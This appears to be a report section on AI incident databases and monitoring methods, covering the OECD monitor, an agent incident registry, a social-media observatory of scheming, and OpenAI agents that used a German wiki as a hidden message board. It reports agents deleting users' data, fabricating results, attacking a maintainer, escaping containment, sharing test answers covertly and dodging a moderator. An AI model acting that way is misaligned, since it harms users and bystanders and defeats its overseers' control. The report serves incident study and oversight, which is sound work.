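5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

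The OECD's monitor runs daily on events that are one to four days old, so it is much faster than the AI Incident Database. The OECD does not verify the news reports the monitor uses, and the software writes each summary when it adds the entry, before later reporting can correct the first accounts.

The hazard category is broad. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Recent entries included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts, a call by experts in Beijing for talks between the US and China, and an argument about whether AI could make Bitcoin crash. None of these entries described a failure, so the total is closer to a count of news stories about AI risk than to a count of AI failures.

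Even the monitor's growth rate is uncertain. Its methodology page gives around ten new entries a day in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month in 2025, which fits the lower figure.

### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is now an open repository independent of government and industry. People submit cases through a form, and the project reviews them against its user guide. AIAAIC says in *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies caused partly by a lack of transparency.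 A public backlash can therefore qualify even if nobody shows that the system malfunctioned.

The only published size for AIAAIC's list is an old figure of "1,000+" cases, from the project's own description as quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. According to that description, the list is organized by the year in which the project added each case.

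The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that a language model classifies 1,600 of the database's records by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker therefore shares the database's delays and omissions.

The AI Incident Tracker's severity labels are rough. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. After the team clarified its instructions, one model agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the team developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents, and the reviewers' low agreement on severity made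 that standard easy to match.

| Database | Who or what adds cases | Size | What qualifies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, which editors check | Record numbers up to 1697, September 2026 | A specific event in which AI helped cause alleged harm or near harm | Weeks to years |
| OECD monitor | Software that sorts news | About 17,000, September 2026 | Actual or plausible harm from AI | One to four days after the news event |
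| AIAAIC | Public submissions, which the project reviews | More than 1,000, an old figure | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Unclear, since the list follows the year of entry |
| MIT tracker | A language model that labels AI Incident Database records | 1,600 | Same as the AI Incident Database | Longer than the AI Incident Database's |

### One event, several entries

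The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board from 11 May to 2 July 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the takeover to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates it to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date and also includes the attack on Hugging Face.

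| | "Covert Coordination" | "Evade Detection" | "Unauthorized Takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Spring 2024 | From May 2023 | None |
| Scale | Over 15,000 edits | Over 15,000 edits | More than 18,000 messages |
| Harm label | Reputational | Reputational | Reputational; economic or property |
| Affected group | General public | General public | Business |
| Other events included | None | None | Attack on Hugging Face |

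The monitor's main list also has an entry dated 4 September 2026 that combines the wiki, the Hugging Face breach and an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By contrast, the AI Incident Database has a single record of the wiki case, *DSEWiki*, with three reports attached. It dates the case to 24 May 2026, while the agents were active, and lists website operators among those harmed.

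The duplicates probably result from the monitor's four-day window. The OECD warns that articles published after the window closes are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", and the wiki story stayed in the news for longer than four days. Benton (2026) reported on 8 September, the week after researchers uncovered the case, that members of the European Parliament were calling for action. The wrong years look like a language model's mistake, since a person reading the news in September 2026 would be unlikely to write 2023. This explanation is a guess, but if an article says only "in May" or "this spring", the model that writes the summary has to supply the year.

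The Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, has at least six entries from a period of 17 days in 2026. Most followed a new development in the story:

- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, on the breach itself.
- 23 July: *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, on a bill that US lawmakers proposed in response.
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, which dates the attack to 11–13 July.
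- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which adds a second victim.
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, on the company's wider inquiry.
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, on how the agents communicated.

A seventh entry, *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*, dated 31 August, probably concerns the same agents. It combines their case with a warning from more than 100 technology companies about AI-driven cyberattacks.

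These errors could seriously mislead an analyst. Suppose someone wants to know how many times a year agents have taken over a website, and the wiki is the only case. The three wiki entries would give these results:

| Basis of the count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Event dates in the three entries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (and one undated) |
| Dates when the entries appeared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

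The analyst would conclude from the event dates that agents took over websites in 2023 and 2024 and then stopped, but would find three takeovers in 2026 from the entry dates, all apparently months after the agents had left the wiki. A larger sample would not cancel out the duplicates, because the events that stay in the news longest get the most entries. As a result, a year with a few famous failures would look worse than a year with many obscure ones.

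### The Agent Incident Registry

Nearly one in five of the candidate incidents collected for *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) was a duplicate. The team, at the software company Anaconda, gathered 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026 from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source or quotation, a vendor and date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every link. Merging the 115 duplicates left 487 records.

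Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team set aside 52 leads without both. A second person then checked all 487 records and their labels. The reviewer could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch mistakes but could not measure whether two people would independently agree.

Each record has labels for who acted, how the case became public and whether anyone suffered harm. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm because a user lost data. EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw, counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The AI Incident Database would exclude many of the registry's demonstrations.

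| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The team's main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. This share depends on which cases people publish, so it is not the rate at which agent failures do damage. One security research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site the share is 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 per cent.

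The mix of cases also distorts comparisons between levels of autonomy. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records on assistants that act only at a user's request and in 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of cases, the shares with realised harm were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents. More autonomy may still be more dangerous, but the registry's records are not enough to establish that.

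The 92 safety failures are the cases closest to what a regulator means by an agent going wrong by itself. They include cases in which agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. The 92 also include failures of physical machines that do not use generative AI, so fewer involve software agents. Only 38 of the 92 are among the 336 records in the main analysis, and 34 of those 38 caused harm. That share is probably high because, as Kumar and colleagues note, sources seldom report safeguards that worked.

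The registry's public sources also reveal little about causes. For 390 of the 487 records, they do not establish whether a safeguard held or failed, and no record establishes what level of access the agent's tools had. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents, so someone outside the company should repeat the classification.

### What the benchmark comparison shows

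Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that measures whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's response. Each of its 1,054 cases pairs one of 17 tools that a user might ask the agent to use with one of 62 attacks.

The registry sorts its cases into 12 kinds of system, such as coding agents, browser agents or groups of agents working together. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of these: 434 to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so none resembles the registry's 92 safety failures. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a live database during a code freeze, as Replit's agent did.

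InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, so this is more a limitation of how people use the benchmark than a fault in it. The figure of three out of 12 is also somewhat arbitrary, because InjecAgent runs in a general-purpose test environment and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which real products its tools most resemble. The finding that the benchmark includes no failures without an attacker is firmer, because it follows directly from the design.

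A test for such failures would vary the agent's workload, permissions and surroundings without adding malicious text. For example, a tester could give a coding agent access to a copy of a database, tell it to change nothing, make one of its queries come back empty, and check whether it leaves the data alone. This scenario is based on Replit's case. The registry can help testers find others, but its counts don't show which scenarios are most common.

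### What databases are good for

Incomplete databases are still useful for finding precedents, because one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. For example, a regulator might receive a complaint that a company's support chatbot let strangers into customers' accounts. The regulator can look up Incident 1510 in the AI Incident Database, in which Meta's support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. It could then ask the company in the complaint whether its chatbot could change account credentials and what checks the chatbot made first.

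Databases also help investigators compare how failures happened. In Incident 1556, an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. In Incident 1542, an OpenClaw agent started deleting Summer Yue's emails, and there was no known attacker. Both agents acted against their owners' interests, but a filter for hidden instructions would have been relevant only to the trading bot. Neither use requires knowing how many similar cases exist, so duplicates and omissions matter much less than they do for a count.

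### What news coverage leaves out

The main databases depend heavily on journalists. The AI Incident Database accepts official documents and, if nothing better exists, social media posts, but its own analysis of incident journalism acknowledges the "centrality, and imperfection" of news as a source. The OECD's monitor uses only news reports, but the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

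Even the fastest database is late because it relies on news. The OECD's delay of one to four days starts when journalists report an event, not when it happens. News of the wiki takeover came out about two months after the agents had stopped, so nobody could have learned of it from the monitor while it was under way.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The tilt towards dramatic stories that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe may also explain this, since an editor has nothing to show when an agent corrupts a spreadsheet.

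Language also affects which incidents are found. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some foreign cases. One editor's search of Kosovo's press produced about 15 records, so similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more.

Media attention also shifts over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper that sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, finds that some themes gain coverage while others lose it or come and go. The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and its record numbers have since more than doubled. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the first ten months of 2025 had already brought more incidents than all of 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though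 they seem to be getting more media attention. Both series measure publicity, so a regulator could not use either trend to judge how often agents fail.

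## Searching social media for failures that users describe

Users post screenshots and complaints on social media about many agent failures that no journalist would cover. The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for such posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre described the observatory's method in an April 2026 paper.

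They were looking for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only the concealment or only the unintended goal. Their total therefore includes agents that openly disobeyed an order as well as agents that hid what they were doing.

The evidence from these searches is the transcript, either as a screenshot or as a link that a chatbot company generates when a user shares a conversation. Anyone with access to X's data can collect these transcripts without legal powers or help from AI companies.

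### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In an invented example, a user posts a screenshot of a coding agent deleting a folder and comments, "Claude did this without asking, wtf".

The search looks for posts that mention AI, contain a word that suggests either misconduct or a strong reaction, and include an image or a shared-chat link. The team used more than 1,000 keywords, mostly variations on 175 base terms such as "lie", "bypass" and "without permission". Reaction terms include "yikes", "wtf" and the skull emoji. The invented post matches these criteria. A photo captioned "Meta's new headset is scary" would also match, because "meta" is on the list of AI terms. The search returned 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

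**Screening.** A fast, cheap language model then rated each post's connection to scheming as none, low, medium or high. The team told it to accept false alarms rather than miss real cases: "When in doubt, rate it higher." This left 183,420 posts, about one in 18. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe these posts in the same words that define the "high" rating, so posts rated "medium" were probably dropped.

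A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post, including any text in its images, and scored the evidence of scheming from 0 to 9. It also rated harm and novelty. This time the team favoured caution and told the model to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain. The model was also told to exclude or heavily mark down several common false positives, including ordinary errors, refusals the developer intended, complaints about political bias, jokes, advertising, and cases where the user had tricked the model into misbehaving. A post without a transcript was supposed to score 0.

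The invented post's score would depend on the screenshot. If it shows the user telling the agent to leave the folder alone, the post might get a 5 or 6. If it shows only the deletion, the post would probably get a 3 or 4, because the user might have asked for the deletion. Of the 183,420 posts, 895 scored 5 or more, about one in 205. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tried to limit the count to deployed systems by excluding posts that the model classified as experiments, but they acknowledge that this classification is imperfect.

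To remove duplicates, software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar wording, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were also somewhat similar, which left 690 groups. Finally, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts, split some and merged others, and ended with 698 incidents.

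| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the screen | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

The last stage matters because it determines which posts count as the same incident. Summer Yue's inbox was the subject of 112 of the 895 posts, and the pipeline counts them as one incident. The review also separated six posts about Claude deleting data, which the software had merged although they described six different losses.

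The reviewers also made the opposite mistake. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two posts reported the deletion of the same production database, two reported a separate case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and one was a round-up of several companies' failures. Two incidents would have been a more accurate count. The database deletion also happened in July 2025, three months before the collection period began, but was counted because someone posted about it in October. The Observatory's dates are therefore publication dates, which can be long after the failure.

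These errors are small compared with the count of 698, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the true number of distinct incidents may be slightly higher or lower. It is also unclear how much people did in the "manual" review, because the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that step.

### What a score of 5 means

A post scores 5 when a transcript or screenshot clearly shows behaviour that looks disobedient or deceptive, and "mundane explanations are less plausible than a scheming-related interpretation". The post must also have at least one weakness: partial evidence, minor behaviour, or some reason to doubt its credibility.

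A score of 6 requires strong evidence of limited behaviour, such as a single unexpected action. A case scored 7 or higher should convince a sceptical expert. A 9 requires unambiguous, verifiable evidence of behaviour that is clearly both strategic and covert.

| Score | Incidents | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

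The total depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 6 would have reduced it to 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 to 30. According to the scoring model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should be a reliable indicator of trends, but the Observatory's headline number starts at 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the scores as a way to decide which cases to investigate first. A low cut-off makes sense for that purpose, because an analyst can discard a weak case after reading it, but it is harder to justify for a total that newspapers will quote.

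### The test on 52 posts

To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts on the same scale. The team had picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour it was looking for and irrelevant posts that the search had returned. If the two ratings were no more than two points apart, their average became the human rating. If the gap was larger, the experts discussed the post until they converged.

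Nine language models then scored each post three times. Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), which weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with their joint ratings, at 0.77, and four models, including Opus 4.6, reached the level conventionally called "substantial". Agreement between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Averaging two models' scores did not improve on Opus 4.6 alone, so the team used only that model and scored each post once.

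The test shows that a good model can apply the scale about as well as an expert to posts that resemble the 52. This is useful because 183,420 posts are too many to read by hand. The scores of 0.77 for the model and 0.70 for the experts do not show that the model is better. The first measures the model's agreement with an average of two ratings, which is steadier than either one, while the second measures each expert's agreement with a single colleague. The team also chose the best of nine models on the same 52 posts that it used to report the result, which tends to inflate the chosen model's score.

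The measure also barely penalizes a model for rating a post 4 when the experts rated it 5, although that difference removes the incident from the count. Two experts could rate a post 4 and 6 without having to discuss it. Raising the cut-off by one point removes three-quarters of the incidents, so the test cannot establish how accurate the total is.

False positives are a bigger problem, because genuine cases are rare. Suppose the scoring model wrongly gives 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 500. Among 183,420 posts, that would produce about 365 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant, there would be a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors at that rate (0.998^52 ≈ 0.90). The real rate may be much lower or higher. A better check would be for people to score a few hundred posts drawn at random from the 895, without seeing the model's scores.

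The 52 posts also tested only the scoring model. They do not show how many of the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model rejected were genuine cases, or whether Claude is more lenient when the misbehaving agent is also Claude.

Small tests are common in this work because expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's test, for example, used ten incidents.

### Three incidents, from minor to serious

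Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one of the Observatory's more recent cases. An Australian gym member was using an OpenClaw agent as a personal assistant. The agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class, apparently without the user's knowledge, and the user got a place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other member's position. The harm was trivial, but it fell on someone who had nothing to do with the agent and might never have learned why they lost their position.

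In a more damaging case, a user told the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to "clear the cache", meaning temporary files. Without asking for confirmation, the agent deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the files may be unrecoverable.

The only incident to score 8 began in February 2026, when an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

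The evidence for the matplotlib case is unusually good. The proposed change and the blog post were both public, so the story does not depend on a screenshot, and the target confirmed it. The evidence is weakest on the agent's instructions, because outsiders have only the owner's word that these were complete. Shaffer Shane and colleagues find the case worrying because the agent took several steps towards its goal and put pressure on a person who controls widely used software.

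Yet it fits the definition of scheming poorly, because scheming is covert and the agent published its attack for anyone to read. Some of the posts reported that it resubmitted its code under a different persona, which would count as concealment. An incident can score 8 for either severe and strategic behaviour or a combination of disobedience and concealment, so the highest score does not necessarily mark the clearest case of scheming.

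The score also doesn't measure damage. Amazon's cloud division was using the company's coding agent, Kiro, on its own systems when the agent reportedly decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage there. That did far more damage than a hostile blog post. Most of the 698 incidents caused harm that was limited, minor or easy to reverse. Agents work mainly with code and data, where backups can often undo a mistake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that the same behaviour would be much more serious in an agent that controls a payment system or a power grid.

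### Counts since the paper

The Centre updated its figures on 28 August 2026. The most exact press account, 新浪网's Chinese-language *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. The Centre recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

| Period | Incidents | Daily average |
|---|---|---|
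| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The counts fell by about half between March and June before rising again, so the July figure stands out less when compared with March than with June. Higher counts could mean that agents failed more often or only that users posted more about their failures.

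The cumulative total reached 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye and a 新浪网 headline both describe it as more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, but the text of the 新浪网 article gives no start date, so the total may include the incidents from autumn 2025. The sources also disagree about when the Observatory began. The 新浪网 article says the Centre set it up in February 2026, Eastern Eye says monitoring started in November 2025, and the paper's data begin in October. The team may have collected the earlier posts afterwards, since X keeps old posts.

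No newer count appears to be public. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a late-November article covering the autumn's incidents in detail, still quotes the August figure of 11.3 a day. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that searching public posts could detect a failure within minutes, but the July total was published four weeks after the month ended. The Centre may pass urgent cases to the government sooner.

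### Faked screenshots

Screenshots of chats are easy to fake because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking one. Some people have a reason to, since shocking stories about AI attract attention. A user can also post a genuine transcript but leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to reject the kinds of post most likely to contain fakes, such as promotions, scams and jokes, and to give lower scores to posts whose context is unclear. They regard shared-chat links as highly reliable because users cannot alter the linked conversations. They also do not need every report to be true, because they use the collection to find hypotheses, watch for spikes and identify cases worth checking.

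Links to conversations are the most reliable evidence of chatbot failures, but they help less with agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that much of what agents do takes place outside chatbot conversations, in a command line or a coding tool, where users have to capture it with screenshots. Even a genuine link may not show standing instructions that the user gave the chatbot beforehand.

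Relying on aggregate trends works only if fakes are rare or appear at a steady rate. If a famous case prompted a wave of fakes, they would create the kind of spike the Observatory is meant to detect. A model that judges whether screenshots are plausible will also do worst with careful forgeries, because they are made to look plausible.

Researchers can learn more about a single alarming case by asking the person who posted it, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest doing when the use of the data requires it. They also researched the background of some incidents themselves. They could not authenticate one of their most striking finds, a screenshot that seems to show Claude trying to mislead a second model that summarises its reasoning for the user, so they present it as something to test in experiments.

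### Scheming or malfunction

The Antigravity case also shows how hard it is to interpret a genuine transcript. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent "misinterpreted" the instruction to clear the cache, which describes an error. They had instructed the scoring model to treat a case as a mundane error if in doubt. The drive deletion still passed the cut-off, which is supposed to require that a mundane explanation be less plausible.

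They call this perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the request or lost track of it. They accept that such mistakes may explain the more severe harms in their collection, and that the evidence does not conclusively establish scheming in any of these cases.

Many of the incident summaries rely on an agent's confession, which is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In one case, a coding agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation is weak evidence for the same reason as the apologies to Summer Yue and Jason Lemkin. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a similar warning about reasoning traces and advise extra caution with incidents that depend mainly on them. They put more weight on what an agent did.

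Evidence from before an agent's confession is more useful than the confession itself. Suppose an agent tells its user that it has saved a file when it has not. If the log shows that the agent received an error message and left it out of its report, deception becomes more likely. If the log shows no attempt to save and no error, the agent may have mistaken a planned step for a completed one. Few users post enough of the log to distinguish these cases.

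A third explanation for some cases is that an outsider manipulated the agent. A stranger asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency project's funds for four units of another currency, worth a few hundred dollars at most. The agent sent about $270,000 in the project's own tokens, and their price then fell by 60 per cent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as social engineering combined with poor judgement. American federal guidance would probably not treat it as a control incident, because an adversary prompted the payment, though the agent sent far more than the stranger had asked for.

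Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the ordinary explanations to become less convincing as models improve, since a capable agent should understand a simple order. That is reasonable for short tasks, but people also give better agents longer tasks, and an instruction from the beginning can still drop out of the text the model receives. The cause matters more for fixing a failure than for warning people about it. If an agent in a popular coding tool can erase a whole drive without asking, other users need to know at once, whichever explanation proves correct.

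### One platform and mostly one profession

The Observatory searches only X because X has many professional users of AI and some earlier failures, including Replit's, became public there. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the incidents recorded in 2026, after noticing them in their own work. Coding agents are therefore likely to be over-represented. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the data may under-represent consumer chatbots, healthcare, education and government.

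Requiring an image or link narrows the sample further by excluding posts that describe a failure only in words. The published search terms are all in English, apart from emoji and product names. Some complaints in Japanese could still match through a product name and a skull emoji, but many would not.

The team replies that these gaps make the count too low. Developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that an agent has done something unusual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is "almost certainly higher", but that nobody can estimate by how much without the companies' internal data. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report of the August findings, also calls the data partial but notes that no other comprehensive public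 monitoring system exists.

The reply is convincing for failures in general, but failures that rarely happen could still be overcounted, because false positives can outnumber real cases. The team's plan to add Reddit and the software platform GitHub would bring in more cases, but mostly from the same kind of technical user. Finding reports from hospital or school staff would require searching other sources.

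### The label "loss of control"

The April paper counts "scheming-related incidents", while the Observatory's name and later updates use the term "loss of control". According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory defines a loss-of-control incident as one with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. The new term therefore covers roughly the same events as the old one, but readers are likely to take it to mean something much worse.

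Other definitions of loss of control are far stricter. As Hindustan Times summarises it, the definition that a United Nations scientific panel adopted in September 2026 requires that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The gym case meets neither definition. Summer Yue's case comes closer because her agent ignored her messages, but she stopped it by killing its processes.

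*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, so small and large events can share that heading without being confused. It ranks events by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. The gym case would be low on both. An agent that copied itself to other companies' computers might do little damage at first but still rank high on persistence, which makes it a better reason for an early warning than a single deleted folder.

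The Observatory states that most of its incidents caused no significant harm. It counts them as precursors, because an agent that ignores a small instruction may do the same when the stakes are higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to the near-miss reports used in aviation. According to the Romanian report, Shaffer Shane told the *Guardian* that people sometimes assume such behaviour appears only in tests, but his team sees similar behaviour in wider use. The 698 incidents support that claim, because a handful of well-documented cases is enough to prove that the behaviour occurs outside tests.

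The total can mislead when other people repeat it without the definition. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor, presents the Observatory's July figure as more than 300 incidents in which AI systems "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". The entry omits that most cases were minor.

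The count also supports policy demands. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. Eastern Eye adds that the researchers want governments to have emergency powers, including the ability to restrict AI services temporarily. Because both proposals concern serious cases, the relevant figure is the number of those cases. Eastern Eye reports that a growing proportion of incidents fall into the higher-severity classes, but gives no numbers. The April paper did publish the distribution of its evidence scores. Monthly totals by evidence score and by harm would show whether July's extra 148 incidents were mostly minor problems for programmers or included any that a government might need to stop.

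## Finding the traces agents leave on public websites

The Loss of Control Observatory can find a failure only after a user has noticed it and posted about it. But when an agent edits a wiki, pastes text on a sharing site or asks a public service to check a web address, the site often keeps a dated record that anyone can read, even if no user notices the failure. In 2026, four independent researchers used such records to uncover the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on the German wiki DseWiki.

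### The DseWiki case

DseWiki is about 25 years old and almost abandoned, with around 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, members of the Nightingale collective, published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki.

The agents were working inside OpenAI, in either training or testing, not for customers. They had to look up statistics on the web under time limits. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, but only about a minute for each follow-up. Many agents received the same questions, so one that had seen the follow-ups could tell the others what they were. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web but not write to it.

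The dates below come from the researchers' report and from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first write to DseWiki, posting lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the pages and starts to clean up |
| 16 June | Agents begin to message one another in large numbers and make about 13,000 edits in a week |
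| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and make copies with names late in the alphabet |
| 21 June | Visits begin from internet addresses registered to OpenAI |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last, short burst of edits on another topic |

Several accounts give 11 May as the start of the DseWiki activity, but that is the date of the test edits elsewhere. The wiki's log is a better source for dates than any news story or the OECD monitor's misdated entries.

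The German wiki's moderator noticed the agents' pages in early June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* describes five days in which the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and the moderator restored it nine times. The moderator took the pages for spam, a reasonable guess when an old website suddenly fills with machine-written text. The wiki had nobody who would recognise the pages as the work of a developer's agents and tell an authority.

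### What the researchers counted

The researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. About 17,000 of these were edits on DseWiki that appeared to come from agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 posts on DseWiki, which is probably a misreading of the total.

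The posts carried more than 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ because one agent could use several names and two could pick the same one. The number of edits is also a poor measure of the number of conversations, because agents sometimes split a single dataset across several pages. The wiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, but a few deleted pages cannot be recovered.

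### How the researchers found the wiki

After the Hugging Face attack in July, the team searched the internet for other agents. Willison quotes an appendix in which they describe asking Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write on. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, the model named UseModWiki, an old wiki program. DseWiki appears to run on UseModWiki or a descendant of it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that researchers also asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue.

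The team started its search by guessing where agents would go. It didn't need leaks or access to OpenAI's systems.

### Linking the agents to OpenAI

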